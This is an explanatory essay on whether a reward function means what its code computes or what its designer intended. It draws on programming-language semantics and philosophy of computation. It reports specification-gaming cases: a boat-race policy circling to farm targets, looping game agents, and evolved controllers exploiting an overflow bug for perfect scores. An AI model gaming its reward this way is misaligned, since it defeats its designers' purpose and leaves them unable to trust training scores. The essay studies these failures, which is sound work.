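# Whether a Reward Function Means Its Computation or Its Designer's Purpose

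## What is a reward function, and why is its meaning disputed?

A reward function is a piece of code, or sometimes a trained model, that assigns a number to what an AI system does. Developers use these numbers in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error that makes behaviour with high numbers more frequent. Reinforcement learning produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and developers now use it to teach large language models mathematics and coding. Dharna, Lu and colleagues describe these uses in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers who worked on them.

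People disagree about what a reward function's code means. One view is that it means whatever it computes, which the programming language completely determines. The other is that it also means what its designer wanted, because otherwise nobody could call a reward function wrong, and people regularly do.

### How rewards train a policy

Training runs in small steps. At each step the agent, which is the system in training, receives a description of the current state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, the reward function produces a number, and the cycle repeats until the episode (one game, say) is over. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that has to put away a mug: actions that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in the sink, earn a positive reward, and breaking the mug earns a negative one. What counts in the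 end is the sum of the rewards over the episode, known as the return:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A training algorithm adjusts the policy, usually over many episodes, to increase the expected return. Many algorithms also discount rewards, giving less weight to those further in the future. The agent receives only the reward function's numerical output, so an agent of this simple kind has no opportunity to interpret the function's source code.

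A reward function written for a realistic task tends to have several terms. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote reward functions for a car-racing game. Common terms in the 200 functions that the researchers analysed included forward progress, avoiding collisions, clean overtaking and a bonus for crossing the finish line.

Video games offer a short cut, because they already keep score. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, gave researchers a common interface to games for the Atari 2600 console and defined the reward game by game, typically as the difference in score from one frame to the next. *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016) states the same rule as the score at time t less the score at t−1. In code it comes to one line:

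```
reward = score_now - score_before
```

Adding up these differences over an episode cancels every score except the first and last. If S is the score, then (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) = Sₙ − S₀. In a game that starts at zero, the return is the final score, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

### The CoastRunners case

CoastRunners is a computer game about a boat race. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no points directly for progress along the course.

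Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described what followed in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Their team assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems perform at racing games. The trained policy steered the boat into an isolated lagoon instead of racing. There it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was still on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

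This happens because the return is a sum of rewards with no penalty for circling. Each loop of the lagoon adds the value of three targets to the score and brings the boat back to where it started, ready for another loop.

Later retellings differ in the details. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI ran it in Universe, its platform for training agents on games and websites. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps toward a goal, and says they changed the best available policy from racing to circling. This section follows OpenAI's first-hand account, in which the score was the whole reward.

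The one-line reward is a slight simplification. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the platform could read the scores of Atari games from the computer's memory, but not those of Flash browser games, because each Flash game stored its score differently. A neural network read the digits off the screen instead.

Agents have exploited the score in other games besides CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) released more than a thousand older console games for research, again using the increase in score as the reward. Its developers found numerous games in which agents farmed points instead of completing what they called the "implicit mission". In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, characters went round in endless loops. Bellemare and colleagues had found a related problem in 2012. In Tennis and a few other Atari games, doing nothing outscored the agents they had trained, because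 a player who does not play never loses a point.

### Actual computation, intended computation and purpose

"What the reward function means" can refer to three things. The *actual computation* is the output the code gives for each input when it runs correctly. For example, if the score was 1,200 a step ago and is 1,300 now, the single line of code outputs 100. The *intended computation* is the output the designer meant the code to give for each input. The *purpose* is the result in the world that the designer wrote the code to achieve, which for CoastRunners was an agent that races well.

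A bug can make the actual computation differ from the intended one. If the programmer had subtracted the two scores in the wrong order, the same step would have produced −100, and training would have favoured a boat that avoids targets. The reward would also be wrong if the network that reads the screen misread the 3 in 1,300 as an 8, which would make the reward for that step 600. In both cases, the programmer would say the code was supposed to give 100.

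Nobody at OpenAI could have made that protest about the lagoon, because the team meant to reward increases in score and the code did so. Clark and Amodei report no programming error and attribute the failure to their assumption about what the score would reflect. The actual computation matched the intended one at every step, including those in the lagoon, but it did not achieve the team's purpose.

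A programmer can fix a reversed subtraction by swapping the terms and keep the plan behind the code, but CoastRunners needed a different plan. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) uses one candidate, a reward whose main term measures how far the car has advanced along the centre line of the track since the last step. This term also subtracts a quantity's value one step earlier from its current value. But a car that drives in a small circle loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so it earns nothing overall.

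Whether a reward function serves its purpose depends on the game as well as the line of code. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon, and they conclude that one has to consider the reward together with the whole environment. This is a conjecture about CoastRunners, but the Gym Retro games give it some support. The same subtraction defines the reward in all of these games. It sent two characters into endless loops, but it worked well enough in the shooting game Gradius, where points come from hitting enemies and the remaining skill is to dodge.

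*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes the separation exact by giving each of its small grid-based test environments two functions: a reward function that the agent observes, and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers actually want. In its toy version of the boat race, the track is a ring of eight squares, and every second square has an arrow pointing clockwise. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which uses this environment, reports that each move subtracts 1 from the reward and entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow adds 3. The hidden score goes up with every clockwise move and down with every counter-clockwise one.

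A boat that laps the track enters an arrow square on every second move, so its visible rewards run 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. A boat that repeatedly steps onto an arrow square and back off gets the same visible rewards. But the lapping boat's total hidden reward keeps climbing, while the shuttling boat's stays at zero. Policies that the researchers trained only on the visible reward learned to shuttle on their own.

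In a toy environment, designers can write their purpose down as a second function. In real cases they mostly cannot. Leike and colleagues say that this hidden function then exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and that even the designer has no access to it. Even for CoastRunners, descriptions of the purpose differ. OpenAI says the boat should finish quickly and preferably ahead of the others, DeepMind says it should finish as quickly as possible, and Dharna and colleagues say it should win. A boat that won slowly by blocking its rivals would meet Dharna and colleagues' description but not DeepMind's. By contrast, everyone who can program will agree on the result of the subtraction in the reward function.

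### The no-gap view

That contrast is the strongest argument for the view that a reward function needs no interpretation. In *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (2023), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann sets out the reasoning behind this view for programs in general, though he does not accept it. Lawyers, he explains, interpret an ambiguous text to choose among its possible meanings. When a word such as "tall" is too vague to settle a question, they turn to other sources, such as the drafters' goals. On the simplest theory of what programs mean, code requires neither step, because people can run a program to find out what it does.

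The same reasoning has a commercial form. Promoters of smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically, have argued that code rids a contract of ambiguity. Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, illustrates their case with a vending machine: the instruction to release the item in row C4 once the buyer has inserted $1.50 leaves nothing for a judge to construe. (He thinks the promoters are wrong as well.)

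For reward functions, the argument runs as follows.

1. A text needs interpretation only where it allows more than one reading.
2. The operational semantics of a programming language, that is, the rules that say step by step how each program executes, allow exactly one reading of a reward function.
3. Therefore a reward function leaves nothing to interpret.

On this no-gap view, CoastRunners is easy to describe. The code assigned a number to every moment in the lagoon, any competent programmer would have worked out the same number, and the policy collected the rewards available. OpenAI chose a poor thing to reward, but the content of the code is still clear, just as a bathroom scale is still easy to read when it is a poor measure of fitness.

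Both premises can be challenged. Lawyers sometimes ask about a statute's purpose even when its wording is clear, which suggests that ambiguity may not be the only reason for interpretation. Grimmelmann denies that technical facts alone determine what a program means, because people first have to agree on the rules of the programming language.

### The argument from error

The opposing argument starts from how people describe the reward. OpenAI used "faulty" in its title and called the reward "misspecified" in the text. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as one where the reward signal itself is flawed. If these descriptions are right, the reward code itself can be wrong.

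1. The CoastRunners reward was wrong, although it computed just what its designers meant it to compute.
2. Nothing is wrong except by some standard that it fails to meet.
3. The code's own outputs cannot be that standard, because code always agrees with its own outputs.
4. Therefore the standard lies outside the code, in what the designers wanted it to achieve, and whoever leaves this out has not fully said what the reward function means.

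Grimmelmann makes a closely related point about bugs. Suppose a cash machine pays out $1,000 to anyone who holds down the right six buttons at once. If the program means whatever it does, there are no grounds for calling this a bug, so a theory of program meaning needs a standard of correctness from outside the program. The cash machine is an easier case than the boat because presumably no one at the bank intended the software to respond to the six buttons that way, so the intended computation can be the standard. In CoastRunners, the code performed exactly the computation intended. If it was still wrong, the standard has to be the designer's purpose, which is further from the code and, as the three versions of the boat race show, harder to state.

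A defender of the no-gap view can grant nearly all of this, including that the reward was wrong and that the standard came from outside. But a key that opens the wrong door is also wrong by an outside standard, and nobody concludes that the key has a second meaning. On this reply, the argument proves that people evaluate reward functions by their purposes, but its premises don't support the rest of its conclusion, about meaning. Leike and colleagues make a similar concession when they allow that their tests can seem unfair to the agent, which they judge by a function it never observes.

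The reply is that a reward function, unlike a key, is meant to stand in for a goal. Clark and Amodei hoped that safety research would teach developers to specify goals that AI agents cannot misinterpret. "Misinterpret" is a natural word for people who regarded the score as their way of saying "win the race", though it is an odd one for an agent that received a stream of numbers and never saw the code.

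## Do the programming language and the machine fix what a reward function computes?

The no-gap view depends on the premise that a language's operational semantics allow exactly one reading of a reward function. For code as simple as the CoastRunners reward, anyone can check this by hand.

### Deriving the reward from rules

An operational semantics has a rule for each kind of expression in the language. The rules refer to a *state*, which is a record of the current value of every variable. Let s be the state at a step where score_now is 1,300 and score_before is 1,200. The notation ⟨P, s⟩ ⇓ r, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, means that running P in state s produces the result r. The reward line needs three rules:

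```
Variable:       ⟨x, s⟩ ⇓ the value of x in s

Subtraction:    ⟨a, s⟩ ⇓ m       ⟨b, s⟩ ⇓ n
                ----------------------------
                   ⟨a - b, s⟩ ⇓ m − n

Assignment:             ⟨e, s⟩ ⇓ v
                ----------------------------
                ⟨x = e, s⟩ ⇓ update(s, x, v)
```

When a rule has a horizontal line, what is below the line follows if everything above it holds. To apply the subtraction rule, one works out each side and then subtracts the results. Grimmelmann gives a rule of the same form for addition. To apply the assignment rule, one works out the right-hand side and stores the value. The expression update(s, x, v) means the state s with only the value of x changed, to v.

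The reward line takes four steps:

1. ⟨score_now, s⟩ ⇓ 1300, by the variable rule.
2. ⟨score_before, s⟩ ⇓ 1200, by the variable rule.
3. ⟨score_now - score_before, s⟩ ⇓ 100, by the subtraction rule.
4. ⟨reward = score_now - score_before, s⟩ ⇓ update(s, reward, 100), by the assignment rule.

None of the steps involved a choice, because exactly one rule fits each kind of expression and each rule yields one result. Everyone who starts from s therefore gets a reward of 100. Longer programs built from such rules also produce at most one result, because each piece passes a single result to the piece that contains it. If a loop runs forever, the program produces no result.

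Computer scientists also use denotational semantics, which pairs a program with a mathematical function from states to states and omits the steps in between. The function may be partial, with no value for states from which the program never finishes. For the reward line, the function takes any state and returns the same state with the reward replaced by the difference between the two scores. Two programs can take different steps and still have the same denotation. For example, `reward = -(score_before - score_now)` subtracts in the reverse order and then flips the sign, but it gives the same outputs as the original line. A denotational semantics describes the actual computation as the outputs for each input, and the line has one meaning on either approach.

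### Where the rules get their authority

The derivation assumed the three rules. Grimmelmann objects that people had to agree on them first, and he reaches this objection by distinguishing three meanings that a program can have.

The *naive functional meaning* of a program is the effect it has on a particular computer on a particular occasion, including the effects of any hardware errors. For example, if a cosmic ray flips one bit in memory, a reward of 100 stored as a 32-bit integer can become 1,073,741,924. The *literal functional meaning* is the effect the program would have on a computer that correctly implements the language, so the reward would still be 100. The *ordinary functional meaning* is what reasonable people in the programmer's position, knowing what the programmer knows, would expect the program to do if it had no bugs.

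Training follows the naive meaning. If the algorithm receives 1,073,741,924, it uses that number to update the policy. The developers need the literal meaning to explain why they want to discard the episode.

To separate literal from ordinary meaning, Grimmelmann imagines writing a program to draw an octagon. By mistake, it turns 135 degrees at each corner instead of 45 and draws an eight-pointed star. The program's literal meaning is a star, and its ordinary meaning is an octagon. He argues that debugging makes sense only if a program can have both, because the ordinary meaning gives the programmer a reason to prefer the octagon, and the literal meaning, which differs from what the programmer wanted, gives them something to fix.

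Grimmelmann's main claim is that a program's literal meaning depends on agreement among programmers, and so isn't a purely technical matter. Any Python programmer knows that the expression `2 ** 3` has the value 8. Programmers' habits can't fully explain this, because a novice who has never seen the symbol `**` can run the expression and also get 8. The software that happens to run the expression can't explain it either, because anyone may modify Python's interpreter, the program that executes Python code. If Grimmelmann changed his own copy so that `**` multiplied, it would print 6. That answer would be wrong, he says, because the community of Python programmers has agreed on what Python is.

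Communities record such agreements in manuals, formal rules like the three above, and test cases that pair an input with the expected result. They also adopt reference implementations, which are versions of the language's software that count as correct by definition. The CPython interpreter is Python's reference implementation in practice, although nobody has made it official.

The text of a program does not determine which language it is written in. Grimmelmann reproduces a few lines of code that form a valid program in six languages: Perl, C, the Unix shell, Brainfuck, Whitespace and Befunge. Characters that are instructions in one language are comments or dead text in another, so the code has no definite meaning until someone picks a language, though the C, Perl and shell versions all print the same word. Two versions of Python can differ more. Dividing whole numbers with a single slash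 discards the remainder in Python 2 and keeps the fraction in Python 3. With `reward = targets_hit / targets_total`, a boat would earn 0 in Python 2 until it had hit every target, but in Python 3 its reward would rise with each hit.

Grimmelmann concludes that literal and ordinary meaning are both social. A computer is "correctly functioning" only if it meets a specification that programmers accept, and a program is "bug free" only if it meets expectations that programmers and users share.

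A defender of the no-gap view can accept most of this. The rules of chess are conventions too, and two players who know them won't disagree about whether a position is checkmate. Grimmelmann himself holds that once a community has agreed on a specification, nobody can accurately claim that a program has effects other than those that follow from the specification. The premise therefore needs the condition that the reader knows the language and its version, but the code still has only one reading.

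The ordinary meaning of this reward function is the computation OpenAI's team intended, not the purpose they had for it. Grimmelmann's list of bugs could cast doubt on this, because it includes incorrect assumptions about the world as well as typing errors, and the team assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. If that assumption was a bug, perhaps the ordinary meaning was never the increase in score. But the team were in the programmer's position, and they expected the line to output increases in score. Their expectation that the boat would race was about the result of training, not the line's output.

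### Formal semantics and parallel programs

In a reply published with Grimmelmann's essay, Marieke Huisman, a professor of software reliability at the University of Twente, objects that computer science already has a well-defined concept of a program's meaning, which is its formal semantics. Every other description has to be equivalent to the formal semantics or derivable from it, and if they conflict, computer scientists normally treat the formal semantics as the ground truth.

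Her position suits languages that have a complete formal semantics, which Python's official manual doesn't supply. The *Introduction* to Python's language reference says that the manual uses English rather than formal specifications for everything except syntax and lexical analysis (how the text of a program divides into symbols). It acknowledges that this leaves room for ambiguity, and that a reader who knew nothing else about Python and tried to implement it from the manual would probably end up with quite a different language. Developers write a great deal of reward code in Python, and they usually settle disagreements about what that code means by running CPython. By Grimmelmann's argument, even a formal semantics could overrule CPython only if Python programmers agreed to let it.

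Huisman's example of a parallel program counts more against the no-gap premise than against Grimmelmann. Two computations share a variable x that starts at 0. One reads x, adds 4 and stores the result in x. The other does the same but multiplies by 4. The final value of x is 16 if the addition happens first and 4 if the multiplication does. The language does not specify which computation is faster, so both results are correct.

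Those are the only answers if each computation runs without interruption. If both computations read x while it is still 0, the multiplication may store its result last, overwriting the 4 and leaving x at 0.

A formal semantics can describe this program exactly by listing the permitted outcomes. The program then has one reading but several possible outputs, whereas the no-gap view treats having one reading as the same as having one output. A reward function with the same structure could give different numbers for the same behaviour without any error. Running it many times might not reveal this variation. As Huisman notes, one machine may always execute the same computation first, and the other order may appear only on different hardware.

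In his response, Grimmelmann welcomes the example. He observes that lawyers usually regard such nondeterminism as a defect, although every human-run legal system seems to have it, while computer scientists have developed extensive formal tools to describe it. He does not directly answer the claim about ground truth. He is more interested in Huisman's proposal that programmers write a *contract* for each program, with a precondition that lists the legal inputs and a postcondition that states what the program guarantees for them. For the CoastRunners line, the precondition might be that both scores are whole numbers within the game's range, and the postcondition that the reward equals their difference. The code would have satisfied this contract the whole time the boat was in the lagoon.

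### Overflow, rounding and undefined behaviour

In the subtraction rule, the minus sign in `a - b` is a character in a program, while the one in m − n means subtraction in ordinary arithmetic. The rule is accurate for Python's whole numbers, which can grow until memory runs out. Many other languages store a whole number in a fixed number of bits, often 32, so their rules have to cover results that don't fit.

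In C, the result of a subtraction can depend on the type of number. Unsigned numbers can't be negative, and when a result falls outside their range it wraps round, like a car's odometer turning over. Suppose the boat's score drops from 1,200 to 1,199. Ordinary subtraction gives a reward of −1, but C's rule for 32-bit unsigned numbers gives 4,294,967,295. Any programmer would call this a bug, even though the rules of C fully determine the output.

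Signed numbers can be negative, and for these the C standard makes overflow *undefined behaviour*, which means that it places no requirement at all on what the program then does. Suppose a programmer worries that the score might pass the upper limit of 2,147,483,647 and adds a check:

```
if (score + 100 < score) reward = 0;
```

On a machine where sums wrap round to negative numbers, the condition should be true exactly when the addition overflows. But a compiler, the software that translates C into machine instructions, may assume that undefined behaviour never occurs. Adding 100 would then always give a larger number, so the condition would always be false and the compiler may delete the line. The same source code can therefore set the reward to 0 when compiled without optimisation but not when compiled with it. Both translations comply with the C standard, which does not specify what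 the reward should be in this case, so the literal functional meaning does not determine the reward.

Rounding causes smaller errors, but it affects more reward functions. Machine learning software often stores numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps about seven significant digits. The format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, but the next one it can represent is 16,777,218. If the score rises from 16,777,216 to 16,777,217, the computer rounds it back down and the reward line outputs 0 instead of 1.

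A single subtraction of this kind still has a definite result, because a widely used standard specifies how to round. The result of a long sum, however, can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 from left to right in this format gives 16,777,216, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218. When the reward function is a trained neural network, each output depends on thousands of additions, and the chips that perform them in parallel may not always use the same order. The same behaviour can then receive slightly different rewards on different runs, which is Huisman's example on a small scale.

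Overflow has also produced a well-known failure in training, which Lehman and colleagues describe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The paper collects anecdotes about programs that generate many candidate solutions, score each with a fitness function and breed new candidates from the best. The fitness function does the job of a reward function. In 1997 a researcher named Feldt used this method to evolve software that would brake aircraft as they landed on an aircraft carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The software should stop the plane quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot.

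Feldt expected the problem to take many generations to solve, but evolution almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. The controllers were applying so much force that the number became too large to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded zero force, and therefore no stress on the plane or the pilot.

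Here, unlike in CoastRunners, the actual computation did not match the intended one. Feldt meant the simulator to calculate the force on the plane, but for very large forces it calculated something else. The code was still clear. The evolved controllers could depend on the overflow only because it gave them good scores often enough to survive selection. Feldt missed it because he, like most people, read the formula as school arithmetic. Operational semantics can therefore fix an output that even the code's author does not foresee.

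*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar case involving approximation. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim, using a simulator that calculated motion in small time steps by a simple method. The method worked well for typical movements, but its errors accumulated when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them extra energy from these errors and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. As with the aircraft, Sims intended the code to follow certain equations, and evolution favored behavior that exploited the code's departures from them.

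### Which function does a physical machine compute?

So far the computer has only had to implement its language correctly. Real computers do this within limits, and an anecdote in the same collection shows how a program can fail when it reaches them. For a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One evolved player won many games by immediately moving very far away. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. As written, those opponents could play on a board of any size, but no physical machine has enough memory to run them on every such board.

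The philosopher Saul Kripke used the limits of physical machines in a general argument against functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a computer program. The argument begins with ordinary computers. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs it from a transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. As an example, Burgess compares multiplication with "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product when the inputs are smaller than N and 0 otherwise, where N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. What makes a calculator a multiplying machine and not a nultiplying one?

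For the reward line, the alternative to subtraction would be a function that returns the difference between the two scores when both are below N, and 0 otherwise.

1. A physical machine handles a limited number of inputs before it wears out, so one can choose an N larger than any score it will ever receive. Every correct-looking output it ever produces then fits both subtraction and the rival.
2. One might answer that the machine would have given the true difference for larger scores if it had had enough memory and had never broken down.
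3. But whether something counts as a breakdown depends on which program the machine is running. For a machine that subtracts, an output of 0 for enormous scores is a malfunction. For a machine that runs the rival program, 0 is correct and the true difference is the malfunction.
4. Therefore the answer in step 2 assumes what it was meant to prove, and the physical machine does not by itself determine which function it computes.

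Burgess calls the third step the most crucial point in Kripke's discussion. A malfunctioning machine is one that isn't doing what it is *supposed* to do, and physics doesn't cover what things are supposed to do. Physics can describe whether a machine is malfunctioning as an implementation of a given program only if somebody supplies the program.

The philosopher Jeff Buechner developed the argument in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), where he describes it as a circle. We can't tell which function a machine computes unless we idealise its behaviour by setting breakdowns aside, but we can't tell which events to set aside unless we already know which function it computes. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018), he extends the argument to physical computers in general and warns that we may never know what computers are unless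 someone solves the problem. He leaves open which users would get to settle the matter, if it is settled by stipulation, and what they would have to know.

Many people first respond that an engineer could look inside the machine to see which function it computes. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, presents the argument with Kripke's example, "quus", a function that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Several readers of his post objected that an adding machine is wired differently from a machine that computes quus, even if the two have printed the same answers so far. One, a former programmer, thought the logic gates would settle the question even for a calculator from an alien planet.

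Much of this objection is right, since inspecting a circuit would show whether it contains a special case for 57. But an engineer who predicts a machine's behavior from its wiring assumes that no gear will stick and no component will melt. Feser answers that a machine with a stuck gear might be doing exactly what it should, relative to a sufficiently eccentric program. Another commenter made the same point about a circuit that blows, since engineers design fuses to blow.

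A computer scientist among the commenters pointed out that all real computers quadd, at least in their basic instructions, because there is always a largest number they can handle. With unsigned numbers in C, for example, the chip gives the ordinary sum up to a limit and a different result beyond it, and people still say that it adds. The rival functions often seem absurd only because nobody would design a machine to compute them.

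Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual definition of physical computation can meet Kripke's criticisms without circularity. One way to avoid circularity might be to define normal conditions in physical terms, as a chip's data sheet does by listing the temperatures and voltages at which the chip works. Such a definition doesn't mention subtraction, but someone still has to decide that those conditions count as normal.

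Kripke objected to another proposal, that a machine computes the simplest function that fits its outputs. He said that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpretation. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis look for the answer outside human judgement, in distinctions that belong to nature itself. On their view, if subtraction is a more natural function than its rival, a machine whose outputs roughly match subtraction computes subtraction. Burgess finds this hard to believe but admits that he can offer only an incredulous stare.

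The most useful reply for reward code is one that Kripke himself allows for. The machines people usually discuss, unlike one that fell from the sky, had designers who intended them to run particular algorithms. This doesn't help a functionalist, because no human engineer designed the brain, but human engineers did design the computer that ran CoastRunners. Feser grants that one can ask the programmer, but he thinks this confirms that the machine's physical properties don't settle what it computes.

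He is right about that, and it weakens the no-gap view, whose defenders wanted the content of a reward function not to depend on anyone's intentions. Whether the machine subtracts does depend on intentions, but they are those of the chip designers and the people who maintain the language. An engineer can intend a chip to subtract without having any view about boats. The rival functions also make no difference to training, because they agree with subtraction on every score the machine will ever process, so the rewards and the resulting policy would be the same.

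### A gate that computes AND or OR

Kripke's argument depends on inputs that a machine will never receive, but another argument works even for a perfect machine with only four possible input combinations. Logic gates are the small circuits that make up a computer's processor. One such gate has two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers usually let high voltage stand for 1 and low voltage for 0, but they could do the reverse.

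| Voltages in | Voltage out | Reading if high = 1 | Reading if high = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

In the third column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND. In the last column, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. The gate is the same in both columns. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) conclude in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that a system's physical dynamics do not determine which function it computes, except in special cases.

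The same thing happens to the circuit that performs the reward subtraction. In the usual way of storing negative numbers, flipping every bit of a number n produces −n − 1. If we swap the labels throughout the circuit, the voltages that stood for the scores 1,300 and 1,200 now stand for −1,301 and −1,201, and the output that stood for 100 now stands for −101. Since −1,301 − (−1,201) is −100, the circuit now subtracts and then takes away 1 more, and it does this for every pair of inputs as long as the results fit. The same chip, with the same voltages, performs subtraction under one labelling and a slightly different operation under the other.

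Philosophers disagree about what makes one labelling the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view, on which the function is indeterminate until an agent chooses the labels. Others look at what the system does in its surroundings. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir discusses a device that connects two sensors to a movable arm. In one setting, the sensors send high voltages, one active sensor is enough to move the arm, and Shagrir calls the device an OR gate. In another, the sensors send low voltages, the arm moves only if both are active, and he calls the same device an AND gate. Egan replies in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference comes from how the device responds to different input voltages. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* proposes letting the system's purpose determine which function it computes.

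A reward circuit has surroundings too, since its output goes to a training algorithm. With the usual labels, the algorithm makes behaviour with high numbers more frequent. If we swap the labels everywhere, 100 becomes −101 and 50 becomes −51, so the larger reward becomes the smaller number and the algorithm favours low numbers. We can then describe training as minimising penalties instead of maximising rewards. Developers choose the usual labels because they built the system to maximise a reward, but the policy learns the same behaviour with either set, and the boat still circles the lagoon.

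A computer can execute a program without any information about the program's purpose. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, recalls teaching a class on spreadsheets before he had ever used one. His assistant told him to enter numbers in two cells, type an equals sign in a third and click on the first two. He followed the instructions without realising that he was adding. Rapaport uses the story to argue against Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science who treats a language's semantics as a norm that implementations have to meet and doubts that one can analyse programs without mentioning their intended function. Rapaport thinks one can study a program as a set of instructions to "do A", without reference to a goal. He says that a program that computes a different function from the one intended is still a perfectly good expression of an algorithm.

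The spreadsheet story partly supports the no-gap view, because Rapaport carried out the instructions correctly without knowing what they were for. But the description "adding two numbers" came from his assistant. Someone who knew only which cells to click would have had no reason to choose that description over the many others that fit.

### How much of the premise survives

The CoastRunners line meets every condition the premise needs. It subtracts whole numbers, which in Python can't overflow and works the same way in every version of the language. One process computes it, so no other computation can interfere. If the computer works and we read its voltages as its designers did, each pair of scores gives exactly one reward. Developers can bring most other reward code up to the same standard by recording the language version, avoiding undefined operations and testing extreme inputs. The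 exact output of large neural networks that score behaviour is harder to fix, but it usually varies only by small rounding differences.

The premise is therefore nearly true of ordinary reward code, though for a different reason from the one offered in the no-gap view. The outputs are fixed because programmers agreed on a language and engineers built machines to follow it, and neither group had to know what OpenAI wanted from the boat. The exceptions give little support to the opposing view, because they concern overflowing numbers and competing processes, and the rewards in the lagoon involved neither. If the CoastRunners reward needs interpretation, it must be because even a text with a single reading can need it, contrary to the no-gap view's first premise.

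## What makes a specification a standard that a program can fail?

The argument from error depends on a standard outside the code. In *Computational Intention*, Raymond Turner (2020) traces such standards to a human decision. A description becomes a specification only when someone gives it authority over a program, so that a mismatch between the two counts as a fault in the program.

### A definition and a program

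Turner's example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. For 18 and 12 it is 6. In logical notation, the definition is:

Gcd(x, y, z) := z | x ∧ z | y ∧ ∀w ((w | x ∧ w | y) → w ≤ z)

The expression z | x means z divides x, ∧ means "and", ∀w means "for every number w", and the arrow means "if … then". So z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if it divides both and no larger number does.

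This formula is not yet a specification of anything. It describes a relation between three numbers, and mathematicians can study that relation without a computer. Turner sets beside it a short program based on Euclid's algorithm:

```
read x, y
r := x mod y
while r ≠ 0 do
    x := y;  y := r;  r := x mod y
write y
```

The expression x mod y gives the remainder when x is divided by y. For 18 and 12 the first remainder is 6. The loop then moves 12 into x and 6 into y, the new remainder is 0, and the program writes 6.

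Nothing in the two texts connects them. A person connects them by taking the definition to have what Turner calls "normative governance" over the program. He calls this the intentional side of the relationship. The extensional side is a condition that spells out what it would be for the program to agree with the definition. If P(x, y, z) means that the program writes z when given x and y, the condition is:

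∀x ∀y ∀z (P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z))

In words, whatever the program writes is the greatest common divisor of its inputs.

A mathematician can check this by proving it from the rules of the programming language. A tester can check it by running the program on a computer, but P then stands for a physical process and the condition becomes an empirical claim, which no proof can establish. If a test fails, the cause may be the compiler, the operating system or the hardware, so the tester has to assume that these work before blaming the program. Both the mathematician and the tester use the formula as the standard for judging the program.

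The condition covers only what the program writes, so a program that loops forever and writes nothing satisfies it. Computer scientists call this kind of condition partial correctness, and they usually add a separate requirement that the program finish. Specifications commonly have gaps like this. According to the University of Cambridge's *Is a formal specification complete?*, a list of formal assertions may still allow all sorts of behaviour that the designer knows is wrong. The designer can keep adding assertions, but there is no obvious point at which to stop.

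### The same formula as a theory

In Turner's story, someone finds the program on a scrap of paper and does not know the language. They find software that runs it, try the program on several inputs and guess that it computes the greatest common divisor. The definition and the condition are the same as before, but the definition now serves as a theory of what the program does. If the program output 5 for 18 and 12, the finder would give up the theory, whereas a programmer who had adopted the definition as a specification would fix the program.

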